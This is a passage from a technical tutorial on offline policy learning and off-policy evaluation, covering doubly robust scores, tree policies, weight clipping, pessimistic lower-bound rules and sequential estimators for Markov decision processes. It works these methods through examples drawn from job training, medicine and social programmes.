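The raw comparison was about \$60 too high, and the doubly robust estimate removed nearly all of this bias without using the county.

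Athey and Wager made the choice of policy harder by subtracting a cost of \$140 per quarter for each person treated. This roughly cancels the average benefit, so a policy can gain only by selecting people who benefit more than average. They estimated the models with random forests and searched for the best decision trees of depth 1 and 2. For comparison, they searched with inverse propensity weighting and tried an unrestricted rule that treated everyone whose predicted benefit exceeded the cost.

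The following results use ten-fold cross-validation, which evaluates each tree on people whose data were not used to choose it. The numbers are in dollars per quarter, with standard errors of 26 in the middle column and 28 in the last.

| Method | Gain, estimated propensities | Gain, true propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted rule | 77 | 63 |
| Weighting, depth 1 | 65 | 48 |
| Weighting, depth 2 | 43 | 29 |
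| Doubly robust, depth 1 | 68 | 50 |
| Doubly robust, depth 2 | 91 | 80 |

Athey and Wager's formula calculates each of these gains as the difference between a policy and its opposite. That is twice the improvement over tossing a fair coin for each person, although they describe the gains as improvements over random assignment. The doubly robust depth-2 tree therefore gains about \$45 a quarter per registrant over coin tosses, or \$40 when checked with the true propensities.

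These figures come from the version published in *Econometrica* in 2021. In Athey and Wager's December 2018 draft, the doubly robust depth-2 tree gained \$98 and \$81, close to the published figures, but the weighted depth-2 tree gained \$73 and \$55, much more than the published \$43 and \$29. Athey and Wager replaced an evolutionary search for the trees with an exact one between the two versions, which may explain part of the change.

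The data favour the doubly robust tree, but not decisively. Two policies differ in value only because of the people they treat differently. Assuming scores vary equally for everyone, the standard error of the \$48 gap between the two depth-2 trees would be about \$26 if they disagreed about a quarter of the registrants, and about \$37 if they disagreed about half.

The trees in the draft also varied with the data they were fitted to. When Athey and Wager fitted the doubly robust depth-1 tree to all the data, it treated high-school graduates. In the ten cross-validation rounds, it treated graduates six times and people with children four times. The depth-2 tree combined both rules by treating graduates among people who had earnings three quarters before the study, and people with children among the rest. Its decisions were reasonably stable across the rounds, while the weighted tree often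 reversed its decisions for some registrants.

The models used to compute the scores can include characteristics, such as race, that are excluded from the treatment rule. The programme had enrolled 81% of white registrants and 76% of others. Outside the programme, white registrants earned \$900 a quarter and others earned \$790. Race may therefore have affected both treatment and income, so leaving it out of the models could have biased the scores. But the law may forbid using race to decide who receives a benefit. Athey and Wager used race, ethnicity, age and gender to fit the outcome and propensity models, then excluded them from the characteristics the tree could use. This prevents the rule from using race directly, but does not guarantee equal treatment rates, because graduation and earnings may differ between racial groups.

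### Finding the best policy in the class

The objective jumps whenever a case moves from one side of a cutoff to the other, so analysts cannot maximize it with gradient methods. An exact tree search must instead compare splits, and 20 characteristics with 19,170 distinct values each give 383,400 possible first splits. A depth-2 search must also find the best further split on both sides of each one, which brings the total to roughly 150 billion combinations. Each extra level can multiply the work by another 383,400. Characteristics with few distinct values, such as graduation, greatly reduce the work.

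The usual shortcut is to grow a tree greedily, choosing the best first split and then the best split on each side. One of Athey and Wager's simulations shows how this can fail. Treatment helped people for whom two characteristics had the same sign and harmed everyone else by the same amount. The average effect is zero on both sides of any single split, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing the first one. A depth-2 tree can still represent the best policy exactly, and trees learned by exact search began to find the pattern consistently at sample sizes between 2,000 and 4,000.

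The regret bound still holds if the search falls slightly short of the optimum, as long as the shortfall shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. It does not cover greedy trees, or methods such as support vector machines that replace the objective with a smoother one. Athey and Wager's software, policytree, searches shallow trees exactly. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, it offers a mixture of exact and greedy search for deeper trees. This makes the search feasible but does not guarantee finding the best tree.

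### Several actions and continuous doses

With more than two actions, the analyst can drop the effect score and use the action scores themselves:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat\Gamma_i\big(\pi(X_i)\big).$$

R-universe's *Package 'policytree'* describes the input as a matrix with one column of scores for each treatment. A policy picks one entry from each row, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest total. Zhengyuan Zhou, Susan Athey and Stefan Wager developed this multi-action version in 2018 and proved that regret still shrinks at the best possible rate, $1/\sqrt n$. More actions require more data, because each one appears less often in the log and so has larger weights.

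A price or a dose can take any value in a range, and the value that a policy recommends may never appear in the log. Athey and Wager avoid this problem by deciding only who should get a small nudge, such as a slight discount. The effect score is then the slope of the outcome model plus a weighted residual. If past prices for customers of type $x$ followed a normal distribution with mean $m(x)$ and variance $s^2$, the weight for a price $a$ would be $(a-m(x))/s^2$. The rest of the method is unchanged, because nudging is still a yes/no decision. But the result shows only which customers should receive a small change, not what the best price is.

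Mert Demirer, Vasilis Syrgkanis, Greg Lewis and Victor Chernozhukov proposed a method for choosing the dose itself in 2019. They assume that the average outcome has a known form in the dose, for example a quadratic curve, with coefficients $\theta(x)$ that vary from person to person in an unknown way. Writing $\phi(a)=(1,a,a^2)$ for the quadratic case, the doubly robust score for the coefficients is

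$$\hat\theta(X_i)+\hat\Sigma(X_i)^{-1}\phi(A_i)\big(Y_i-\hat\theta(X_i)^\top\phi(A_i)\big),$$

where $\Sigma(x)$ is the average of $\phi(A)\phi(A)^\top$ among people of type $x$. This matrix plays the part of the propensity, and the bias is again a product of two errors. The assumed curve allows the analyst to estimate the effect of a dose from the outcomes of other doses. If the curve has the wrong form, regret is small only relative to the best policy according to the closest curve of that form.

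### Policies for the worst-off

A policy that maximises the average outcome can leave some people worse off. Fan and colleagues give the example of a diabetes drug that helps the low-risk majority and harms people at high risk. They also note that a job-training policy like the one for GAIN may favour high-school graduates and pass over less educated people who would benefit substantially.

Their alternative is to maximise the average outcome of the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the population, which they call $\alpha$-expected welfare. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary policy value, and letting $\alpha$ approach zero gives the outcome of the worst-off person. The difficulty is that different policies leave different people worst off, so the analyst cannot select the relevant cases in advance. Fan and colleagues use an equivalent formula:

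$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\min(Y(\pi)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $Y(\pi)$ is a person's outcome under the policy. Suppose ten people have outcomes of 1 to 10, and $\alpha=0.2$. The worst-off two average 1.5. With $\eta=2$, only the person with an outcome of 1 falls short, by 1, so the average shortfall is 0.1 and the formula gives $2-0.1/0.2=1.5$. A cutoff of 1 or 4 gives only 1.

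For a fixed cutoff $\eta$, the formula contains an ordinary average of a transformed outcome, $\min(Y-\eta,0)$. The analyst can therefore use the same doubly robust score with this transformed outcome and search for the best policy and cutoff together. The outcome model must now predict the shortfall for every cutoff the search might try. Fan and colleagues derive large-sample bounds on regret for this method too.

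In one of their simulations, a characteristic $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and treatment changes a person's average outcome by $3-5X$. The overall average is therefore highest when everyone with $X$ below 0.6, and only they, receive treatment. But treatment also makes outcomes more variable. At $X=0.5$, it raises the average by 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 3. Outcomes varied far less under the policy that maximised the average for the worst-off tenth than under the one that maximised the overall average, with fewer very bad and very good results.

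This objective also protects against some changes in the population. $W_\alpha(\pi)$ is the lowest average outcome in any subpopulation containing at least a share $\alpha$ of the original population. Choosing a policy with $\alpha=0.25$ therefore makes the average outcome as high as possible for whichever quarter of the population fares worst under that policy.

Fan and colleagues applied the method to experimental data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, which Kitagawa and Tetenov had also used. Policies that targeted the bottom 25% or 30% performed fairly well on a range of goals. Policies that targeted the overall average or the bottom 80% could substantially reduce the welfare of the bottom 25%. But a small $\alpha$ makes the estimate noisier, because it depends mainly on the few people with the worst outcomes, and dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies the noise.

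## Rarely tried actions and confidence in the chosen policy

Athey and Wager's regret bound assumes strong overlap, which many logs lack. For example, doctors may avoid a treatment because it is expensive or risky, leaving few records of its effects. Estimates for such actions are noisy, so the analyst is more likely to pick a policy because its value was overestimated.

### Why the search favours rarely tried actions

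Suppose the doctors in the patient example had treated 2% of mild patients instead of 20%. With a perfect outcome model, the variance of the doubly robust score among mild patients is $\sigma^2/e$, as in the efficiency bound, so it rises from 0.45 to 4.5. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance also grows in proportion to $1/e(x)$ when the outcome model is imperfect.

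This noise does the most harm when some policies have much noisier estimates than others. Suppose one policy has a value of 0.70, estimated with a standard error of 0.01, and 20 rarely tried policies each have a value of 0.65, estimated with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are normal and independent, the highest of the 20 noisy estimates averages about 0.74. An analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimate overall will choose one of the 20 worse policies about 95% of the time.

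Picking the policy with the higher estimate can select the worse one even when there are only two to compare. In an example by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 logged people, the better policy is well represented in the log and the worse one is not, and this rule selects the worse policy 36.5% of the time.

### Self-normalising, clipping and switching

One remedy is to divide by the sum of the importance ratios $w_i$ instead of by $n$:

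$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the doctors happened to treat 12 mild patients instead of the expected 10, the weights would add up to 1,100 instead of 1,000, and dividing by 1,100 would offset much of the excess. This self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes. Its bias is roughly $-\mathbb E[w^2(Y-V)]/n$, which shrinks to zero as the log grows. Wan, Li and Wu (*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, 2026) use the same normalisation to estimate whole outcome distributions, and say that the lower variance typically makes up for the bias.

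Clipping instead replaces any weight above a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$. In the doubly robust score, the correction becomes $\min(w_i,\tau)\,(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i))$, and the bias is

$$-\mathbb E\big[\max(w-\tau,0)\,(\mu-\hat\mu)\big].$$

Clipping causes little bias if the outcome model is accurate where the weights are large. Without an outcome model, clipping is much riskier because the removed weight multiplies the whole outcome rather than just the model's error. With 2% of mild patients treated and $\tau=10$, clipped inverse propensity weighting estimates the value of treating everyone as 0.34 instead of 0.70.

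A switching estimator goes further and, like Tsiatis and Davidian's hybrid, drops the correction entirely for some cases, here those whose weight exceeds $\tau$. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* calls this estimator SWITCH. Its bias is the model's error wherever the weight is too large:

$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1\{w>\tau\}\,(\hat\mu-\mu)\big].$$

The table compares these estimators for the policy of treating everyone, using 1,000 patients, known propensities and $\tau=10$. The outcome model predicts 0.85 for mild patients and 0.45 for severe ones, both 0.05 too low. The figures for self-normalised weighting are approximate.

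| Estimator | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Self-normalised weighting | −0.005 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Direct method | −0.050 | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| Doubly robust | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Doubly robust, switching | −0.025 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| Doubly robust, clipped | −0.020 | 0.017 | 0.026 |

Clipping and switching nearly halve the error of the doubly robust estimator here, but whether they beat it depends on the size of the log. With 10,000 patients and the same threshold, the ordinary doubly robust estimator has an error of 0.016 and the clipped one still has an error of 0.021. Nearly all of the clipped estimator's error is bias, so the threshold should rise as the log grows.

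### Choosing the threshold

Analysts usually tune the threshold by trying several values. Liu and colleagues derived a formula that gives each policy its own threshold for the switching estimator. Let $c_i$ be one divided by the propensity of the action that the policy would choose for case $i$. The threshold minimises

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1\{c_i>\tau\}\Big)^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_i\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}\,c_i^2\,\mathbf 1\{c_i\le\tau\}.$$

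The first term limits the squared bias and the second limits the variance, both relative to the largest possible outcome.

The formula is cautious because it allows for the outcome model being wrong by the full range of the outcomes. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the cases and its chosen action has propensity $e$, dropping the correction for that group alone adds $s^2$ to the first term and removes about $2s/(ne)$ from the second. This therefore helps only if $nse<2$, which means that the log is expected to contain fewer than two cases from the group with that action. The patient example has ten treated mild patients, so the formula would keep their weights, even though switching nearly halves the error when the model is off by only 0.05.

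Using a separate threshold for each policy also makes the search harder, because the objective jumps whenever a policy changes its decision for a case or a weight crosses the threshold. Liu and colleagues search linear rules with a sequence of integer programs. Their regret bound applies to the policy in the class with the highest estimated value, but their search guarantees only a local optimum. The bound also depends on the policy with the least accurate estimate, since the search might choose that policy.

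### Maximising a lower bound

Pessimism, in this literature, means choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. Suppose that with high probability, the estimate $\hat V(\pi)$ is within $R(\pi)$ of the true value for every policy in the class at once. The analyst chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

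$$V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\ge V(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

The regret is at most $2R(\pi^*)$, which depends only on how well the log covers the best policy. The same argument for plain maximisation gives a bound of $R(\pi^*)+R(\hat\pi)$, and $\hat\pi$ could be the policy with the noisiest estimate in the class.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, turned this argument into a method for logs with known propensities. Their penalty is a multiple of the largest of three measures of a policy's inverse propensities, the simplest of which is

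$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{e(\pi(X_i)\mid X_i)}}.$$

In a log of 1,000 cases where the doctors treat 2% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones, this measure is 0.160 for treating everyone and 0.034 for treating only severe patients. Treating only severe patients is the best policy in the example, and the log covers it well because the doctors left nearly all mild patients untreated. Having few treated mild patients therefore barely affects the guarantee.

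If the best policy's actions always had a propensity of at least $\eta^*$, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d/(\eta^*n)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, like the VC dimension. Jin, Ren and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve a better rate in general. Earlier guarantees had the smallest propensity of any action in place of $\eta^*$.

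The method still needs overlap for the best policy. If that policy relies on rarely tried actions, the argument above guarantees only that the chosen policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers well. The penalty also uses the true propensities, and extending the guarantee to estimated ones remains an open problem.

Wan and colleagues also point out that this form of pessimism gives a policy a lower bound of minus infinity if the policy would choose an action with zero propensity for even a few cases. Their alternative assigns the worst possible outcome to those cases and uses the log for the rest. When the outcome is recovery, a policy that chooses a never-tried treatment for 1% of patients loses at most one percentage point. They also extend pessimism from average outcomes to other goals, such as a high average with low variance. Regret still shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt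 n$ if the log covers the best policy.

### Pessimism in the weights themselves

Reducing large weights can have a similar effect to a penalty. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, compares several ways of doing so. For a policy that always chooses action $a$, the weight $1/e$ can become:

| Method | Weight | Propensity 0.02 | Propensity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
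| No change | $1/e$ | 50 | 1.25 |
| Clipping with a floor of 0.1 | $1/\max(e,0.1)$ | 10 | 1.25 |
| Implicit exploration | $1/(e+0.08)$ | 10 | 1.14 |
| Exponential smoothing | $1/e^{0.59}$ | 10 | 1.14 |

When outcomes are never negative, smaller weights lower the estimated values of policies that choose rarely tried actions, so maximising the estimate makes those policies less likely to be chosen. That is why clipped weighting put the value of treating everyone at 0.34. But the effect's direction depends on how the analyst codes the outcomes. If recovery counts as 0 and non-recovery as −1, the true value of treating everyone is −0.30 and the clipped estimate is −0.26, which is too optimistic. A lower confidence bound avoids this problem because it subtracts a penalty whatever the sign of the outcomes.

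Aouali combined smoothed weights with such bounds and found that clipping, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing performed about equally well, while the choice of objective mattered more. With very many actions, optimising the estimated value can be a bigger obstacle than estimating it accurately. Simpler objectives based on weighted log-likelihood did better than sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) studies related objectives for language models. These objectives keep the trained policy near the behaviour policy without using importance ratios.

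### Logs from an algorithm that was learning

Many websites and some clinical trials use algorithms that change their action probabilities as results arrive. Thompson sampling, for example, chooses each action with the probability that it is best, given the results so far. Propensities for apparently poor actions then shrink, and each propensity depends on earlier outcomes.

Ordinary confidence intervals can fail when an algorithm uses earlier results to decide which data to collect next. Suppose a drug has a recovery rate of 50%, the same as the standard treatment. An algorithm checks after every 100 patients who receive the drug, up to 500, and abandons the drug if its observed recovery rate is significantly below 50%. An ordinary 95% interval based on the drug's patients will miss the true rate nearly 10% of the time. When early results are bad by chance, the algorithm stops collecting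 the data that would have corrected the estimate.

Weighting by recorded propensities keeps the scores correct on average, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen, but their spread is still unpredictable. Suppose an algorithm splits its first batch of patients equally between two treatments, then gives 90% of the second batch whichever one did better. The weight for either treatment in the second batch is 1.1 or 10, depending on luck in the first. The estimate's error therefore follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, whereas the usual confidence interval assumes a single normal distribution. In 2021, Vitor Hadad and colleagues proposed reweighting the scores to stabilise their variance and make normal intervals valid again.

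Jin, Ren and colleagues avoid the normal approximation. They base their lower bounds on an inequality that allows the scores to depend on earlier results and the weights to grow without limit. Regret still shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ if the propensities of the best policy's actions stay above a fixed level, however quickly the other propensities shrink. This suits an algorithm that learns well, because it keeps choosing good actions. The guarantee weakens if the algorithm mistakenly chooses the best action less and less often. For example, if that action's propensity falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ cases, the penalty shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/4}$.

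### A floor that holds for every policy

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, developed a version of pessimism that also tells the decision-maker how well the chosen policy will do at worst, with a stated level of confidence. They revised the paper in October 2026. Their rule chooses the policy that maximises

$$\hat V(\pi)-k\,\hat s(\pi),$$

where $\hat s(\pi)$ is the standard error of the estimate. Setting $k=0$ gives plain maximisation.

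For a single policy chosen in advance, $k=1.64$ would give a floor that lies below the true value 95% of the time. That is too small when the analyst picks the policy after seeing the estimates. The rule therefore sets $k$ so that, with 95% probability, the largest standardised error across the whole class,

$$\max_\pi\frac{\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)}{\hat s(\pi)},$$

is at most $k$. Whenever this is true, every policy's value is above its floor, including the value of the policy that the analyst chooses. The analyst finds $k$ by simulating normal errors with the same correlations as the estimates. Similar policies have highly correlated errors, so adding more of them to the class raises $k$ only slightly.

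In the example of one well-studied and 20 rarely tried policies, $k$ is about 2.8. The well-studied policy's floor averages 0.67, and a rarely tried policy needs an estimate of about 0.81 for its own floor to be higher. The analyst now chooses an inferior policy about 1% of the time instead of 95%.

The limit on regret shows where this improvement comes from. Let $s^*$ be the standard error of the best policy's estimate and $s_{\max}$ the largest standard error in the class. Let $q$ be the value of $k$ that gives a 95% floor for the whole class. If there is only one best policy, then with probability of at least about 90%,

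$$\text{regret}\le s^*(1.64+k)+s_{\max}\max(q-k,0).$$

In the example, the limit for plain maximisation is $0.01\times1.64+0.05\times2.8\approx0.16$. Setting $k=q$ removes the second term and lowers the limit to about 0.04. As in the work of Jin, Ren and colleagues, the guarantee depends on the precision of the estimate for the best policy, not on that of the least precise estimate.

The method of Chernozhukov and colleagues can use doubly robust scores with estimated propensities, but its lower bound assumes that the errors are jointly close to normal, which is doubtful when a few huge weights dominate an estimate. The bounds of Jin, Ren and colleagues do not need this approximation, but they require known propensities.

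Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the rule with a field experiment in Kenya that offered people simple ways to save for health expenses. One was a locked metal box, and another was a health pot, a shared fund that members of a savings group could pay into for a specific health product. Each policy assigned one of five options, including no new savings product, to each of four groups defined by sex and marital status, so there were $5^4=625$ possible policies. The analysis used data from 691 people, and the outcome was spending on preventive health products, measured in Kenyan shillings.

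| | Highest estimate | Highest floor | No new savings product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated spending | 890 | 587 | 299 |
| 95% floor | 100 | 366 | 137 |

Both chosen policies gave men the health pot. The policy with the highest estimate gave unmarried women the pot and married women the box, while the policy with the highest floor swapped the women's offers. The first policy's standard error was about 3.6 times larger, and its floor of 100 was below the estimate for offering nothing. The second policy's floor was above that estimate.

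### Dividing a budget among social programmes

Chernozhukov and colleagues also applied the rule to 14 US social programmes that researchers had evaluated in randomised trials. A policy here is a way of dividing a budget among programmes, because the estimates came from separate published studies. The outcome was the marginal value of public funds, the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost. They analysed programmes for people over 25 separately from those for younger people.

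| Age group | Rule | Division of the budget | Estimated benefit per dollar | 95% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Highest estimate | All to an employment programme with wide-ranging support services | 1.39 | −2.14 |
| Over 25 | Highest floor | 97% to Medicaid for single adults, nearly 3% to job training | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Highest estimate | All to Head Start | 1.84 | 0.48 |
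| 25 and under | Highest floor | 51% to Head Start, 49% to college grants in Wisconsin | 1.64 | 0.76 |

Among the adult programmes, Medicaid had an estimated benefit of 1.16 with a standard error of 0.04, while the employment programme had an estimated benefit of 1.39 with a standard error of 1.11. Choosing Medicaid therefore lowered the estimated benefit by 0.23 but removed nearly all of the uncertainty. The small share for job training slightly raised the estimated benefit without raising the standard error, because errors from independent studies partly cancel out.

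The rule took into account the size of the estimated benefit as well as its precision. Year Up, a programme for young people, had the most precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.03, but its estimated benefit was 0.43. Head Start and the college grants had larger estimated benefits of 1.84 and 1.43, with standard errors of 0.47 and 0.38. Splitting the budget between them reduced the standard error to about 0.30.

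These floors cover only sampling error, and only approximately. Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from the published upper limits, some of which came from asymmetric intervals, and assumed that errors in different studies were independent. They also took each study's modelling choices as given, although estimates for early childhood programmes depend on how researchers forecast children's lifetime earnings.

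### Passing over a better policy

A high floor favours policies that researchers have already studied closely. If one of the 20 rarely tried policies in the earlier example had a true value of 0.75, it would be the best of all 21, but the rule with the floor would choose it only about 11% of the time, compared with about 55% for plain maximisation. The rule with the floor would usually choose the well-studied policy at 0.70 instead.

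Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same drawback in simulations based on the Kenyan data and two other experiments, one on reminders and incentives for immunisation in India and one on paying Indian rickshaw drivers to stay sober. They treated the original estimates as the true values, drew new estimates around them 10,000 times, and measured regret as a percentage of the best policy's value.

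| Outcome | Average regret, highest estimate | Average regret, highest floor | 95th percentile, highest estimate | 95th percentile, highest floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations | 8.0 | 8.9 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| Vaccinations per dollar | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Health spending in Kenya | 15.9 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Days worked by drivers | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

For measles vaccinations, the floor lowered average performance slightly but made large losses much rarer. In the Kenyan simulation, it did worse on both measures because the best policy also had the least precise estimate.

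The Kenyan result probably exaggerates the loss from choosing the policy with the highest floor. The simulation treated the original estimates as true, so the policy with the highest estimate was the best by construction, even if it came first in the real data partly by luck. The simulation also drew independent errors for all 625 policies, although many of them treat most people identically. Still, the loss is real, and old data cannot remove it. If a decision-maker always chooses the highest floor and collects no new evidence on other policies, a promising but rarely tried policy will keep its large standard error and may never be chosen.

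## Sequences of decisions and double reinforcement learning

A doctor who sees the same patient every week makes a sequence of decisions, and each decision can change the patient's condition by the next visit. Evaluating a policy separately for each week would give the wrong answer, because treating everyone, for example, also changes how many patients are ill in later weeks.

For such problems, each case in the log is a trajectory, a record of states, actions and rewards over $T$ steps:

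$$(S_1,A_1,R_1,\;S_2,A_2,R_2,\;\dots,\;S_T,A_T,R_T).$$

The state $S_t$ is what the log records about the case just before action $A_t$, and the reward $R_t$ is the outcome of that step. The number of steps $T$ is the horizon. The policy value is now the expected total reward, $V=\mathbb E_\pi[R_1+\dots+R_T]$, where $\mathbb E_\pi$ means the average if the target policy made every decision. In place of the outcome model there are two value functions:

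$$q_t(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T}R_k\,\Big|\,S_t=s,A_t=a\Big],\qquad v_t(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,q_t(s,a).$$

The first is the expected reward from step $t$ onwards if the case is in state $s$, receives action $a$ now and follows the target policy afterwards. The second averages the first over the target policy's choice of action.

A decision problem is a Markov decision process if the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually assume this property, called the Markov property, but statisticians who study medical treatment over time usually do not.

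As a running example, suppose each patient starts each of 20 weeks either well or ill. A patient treated in a given week ends it well with probability 0.8, and an untreated patient does so with probability 0.4, regardless of their state at the start. The reward is 1 for each week that the patient ends well. In the logged data, doctors tossed a coin every week to decide whether to treat. The target policy always treats, so its value is $20\times0.8=16$.

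Unconfoundedness and overlap must now hold at every step, given the history recorded so far.

### Weights that double every week

Let $w_t=\pi(A_t\mid S_t)/e(A_t\mid S_t)$ be the importance ratio at step $t$. A trajectory is representative of the target policy up to step $t$ only after weighting by the cumulative ratio

$$\rho_t=w_1w_2\cdots w_t.$$

In the example, $w_t$ is 2 for a week with treatment and 0 for a week without it. After 20 weeks, one trajectory in $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ matches the target policy throughout, and its weight is 1,048,576. A log of 1,000 patients has about a 0.1% chance of containing such a trajectory.

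Later actions cannot affect earlier rewards, so each reward needs to be weighted only by the product of the ratios up to that step. The resulting estimate, $\frac1n\sum_i\sum_t\rho_tR_t$, wastes less data. Of 1,000 patients, about 31 received treatment in all of the first five weeks, and about one in all of the first ten. For later weeks, the log usually contains no patient who was treated every week up to that point, so the estimated reward is zero. The estimator is still unbiased because the rare logs that do contain such a patient produce very large estimates.

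### The sequential doubly robust estimator

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust score to this setting by working backwards from the last step. They noticed that each step looks like a single-decision problem in which the outcome is the current reward plus everything that follows. Starting from $\hat\Gamma_{T+1}=0$, the score is

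$$\hat\Gamma_t=\hat v_t(S_t)+w_t\big(R_t+\hat\Gamma_{t+1}-\hat q_t(S_t,A_t)\big),$$

and the average of $\hat\Gamma_1$ over the trajectories is the estimate. With one step, it is the ordinary doubly robust score. Written out in full, it is

$$\hat\Gamma_1=\hat v_1(S_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\big(R_t+\hat v_{t+1}(S_{t+1})-\hat q_t(S_t,A_t)\big),$$

with $\hat v_{T+1}=0$. Each bracket compares what the model expected before a step with the reward and new prospects that followed. If the value functions are right, the bracket contains only that step's luck.

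Even with a perfect value model, the variance can be large because the weights on this luck are still cumulative. In the example, a week's luck has variance $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ and the average of $\rho_t^2$ is $2^t$, so a patient's score has a variance of about 335,500. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 18.3 for a quantity that lies between 0 and 20. Jiang and Li proved that, for discrete states and actions, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance unless the analyst assumes more about the process.

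The value model helps a lot when the horizon is moderate or the policies are similar. Jiang and Li tested the estimator on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. The log held 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps with random actions. For all four target policies, the doubly robust estimator at its best split of the data was more accurate than weighting with all of the data. In a sailing simulation, self-normalised weighting did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of four policies. When Jiang and Li chose between policies by their lower confidence bounds, the doubly robust bounds let them adopt much better policies than weighting did, because weighting's lower bounds were too low to justify adopting a policy far from the logged one.

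Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived a non-recursive form of the doubly robust estimator that doesn't require a fixed horizon, and accepted some bias to reduce its variance. Their weighted version divides each trajectory's cumulative ratio at each step by the sum of the ratios across all trajectories. With a single trajectory, every weight is 1, so the estimator estimates the value of the behaviour policy instead of the target policy. Its average approaches the target policy's value as the log grows. They also blended this estimator with a purely model-based one, choosing the mixture that minimised the estimated mean squared error. In their simulations, the blend's mean squared error was often orders of magnitude below that of earlier methods.

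### Averaging over the routes to a state

None of these estimators uses the Markov property to shrink the weights. In the running example, the outcome of treatment in week 20 does not depend on what happened in week 3. A patient treated in week 20 is therefore informative about that week even if doctors withheld treatment in most earlier weeks.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much this is worth. They derived the efficient influence function, whose variance is the efficiency bound, with and without the Markov property. If $H_t$ is the history of states and actions up to and including $S_t$, then without the Markov property it is

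$$\varphi_{\text{history}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\rho_t\big(R_t-q_t(H_t,A_t)\big)+\rho_{t-1}\,v_t(H_t)\Big]-V,$$

and with it

$$\varphi_{\text{Markov}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\bar\rho_t\big(R_t-q_t(S_t,A_t)\big)+\bar\rho_{t-1}\,v_t(S_t)\Big]-V,$$

where $\rho_0=\bar\rho_0=1$. The formulas differ in only two ways. The value functions depend on the current state instead of the whole history, and the marginal ratio $\bar\rho_t$ replaces the cumulative one:

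$$\bar\rho_t(s,a)=\frac{P_\pi(S_t=s,A_t=a)}{P_e(S_t=s,A_t=a)}=\mathbb E\big[\rho_t\mid S_t=s,A_t=a\big].$$

The numerator is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$ under the target policy, and the denominator is the same probability in the log. As the second equality shows, if what follows a state does not depend on how it was reached, the analyst can replace each trajectory's weight with the average weight of all trajectories that reached the same state and action. This leaves the mean of the score unchanged and usually lowers its variance.

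From week 2 onwards in the example, 60% of logged patients start the week well, compared with 80% under the target policy. The marginal ratio is $0.8/(0.6\times0.5)\approx2.67$ for a well patient who receives treatment and $0.2/(0.4\times0.5)=1$ for an ill patient who receives it. These ratios are the same in week 20 as in week 2.

| | Cumulative ratios | Marginal ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared ratio, week 1 | 2 | 2 |
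| Average squared ratio, week 10 | 1,024 | 2.33 |
| Average squared ratio, week 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.33 |
| Efficiency bound for 20 weeks | 335,544 | 7.4 |
| Standard error with 1,000 patients | 18.3 | 0.086 |

Treating 1,000 new patients for 20 weeks and counting the good weeks would give a standard error of 0.057, so an efficient analysis of the log is almost as precise as a new trial. An analyst who does not use the Markov property would need about 45 million logged patients for the same precision.

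The general bounds have the same form as the bound for a single decision. With the Markov property, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(v_1(S_1)\big)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\Big[\bar\rho_t^{\,2}\;\mathrm{Var}\big(R_t+v_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid S_t,A_t\big)\Big],$$

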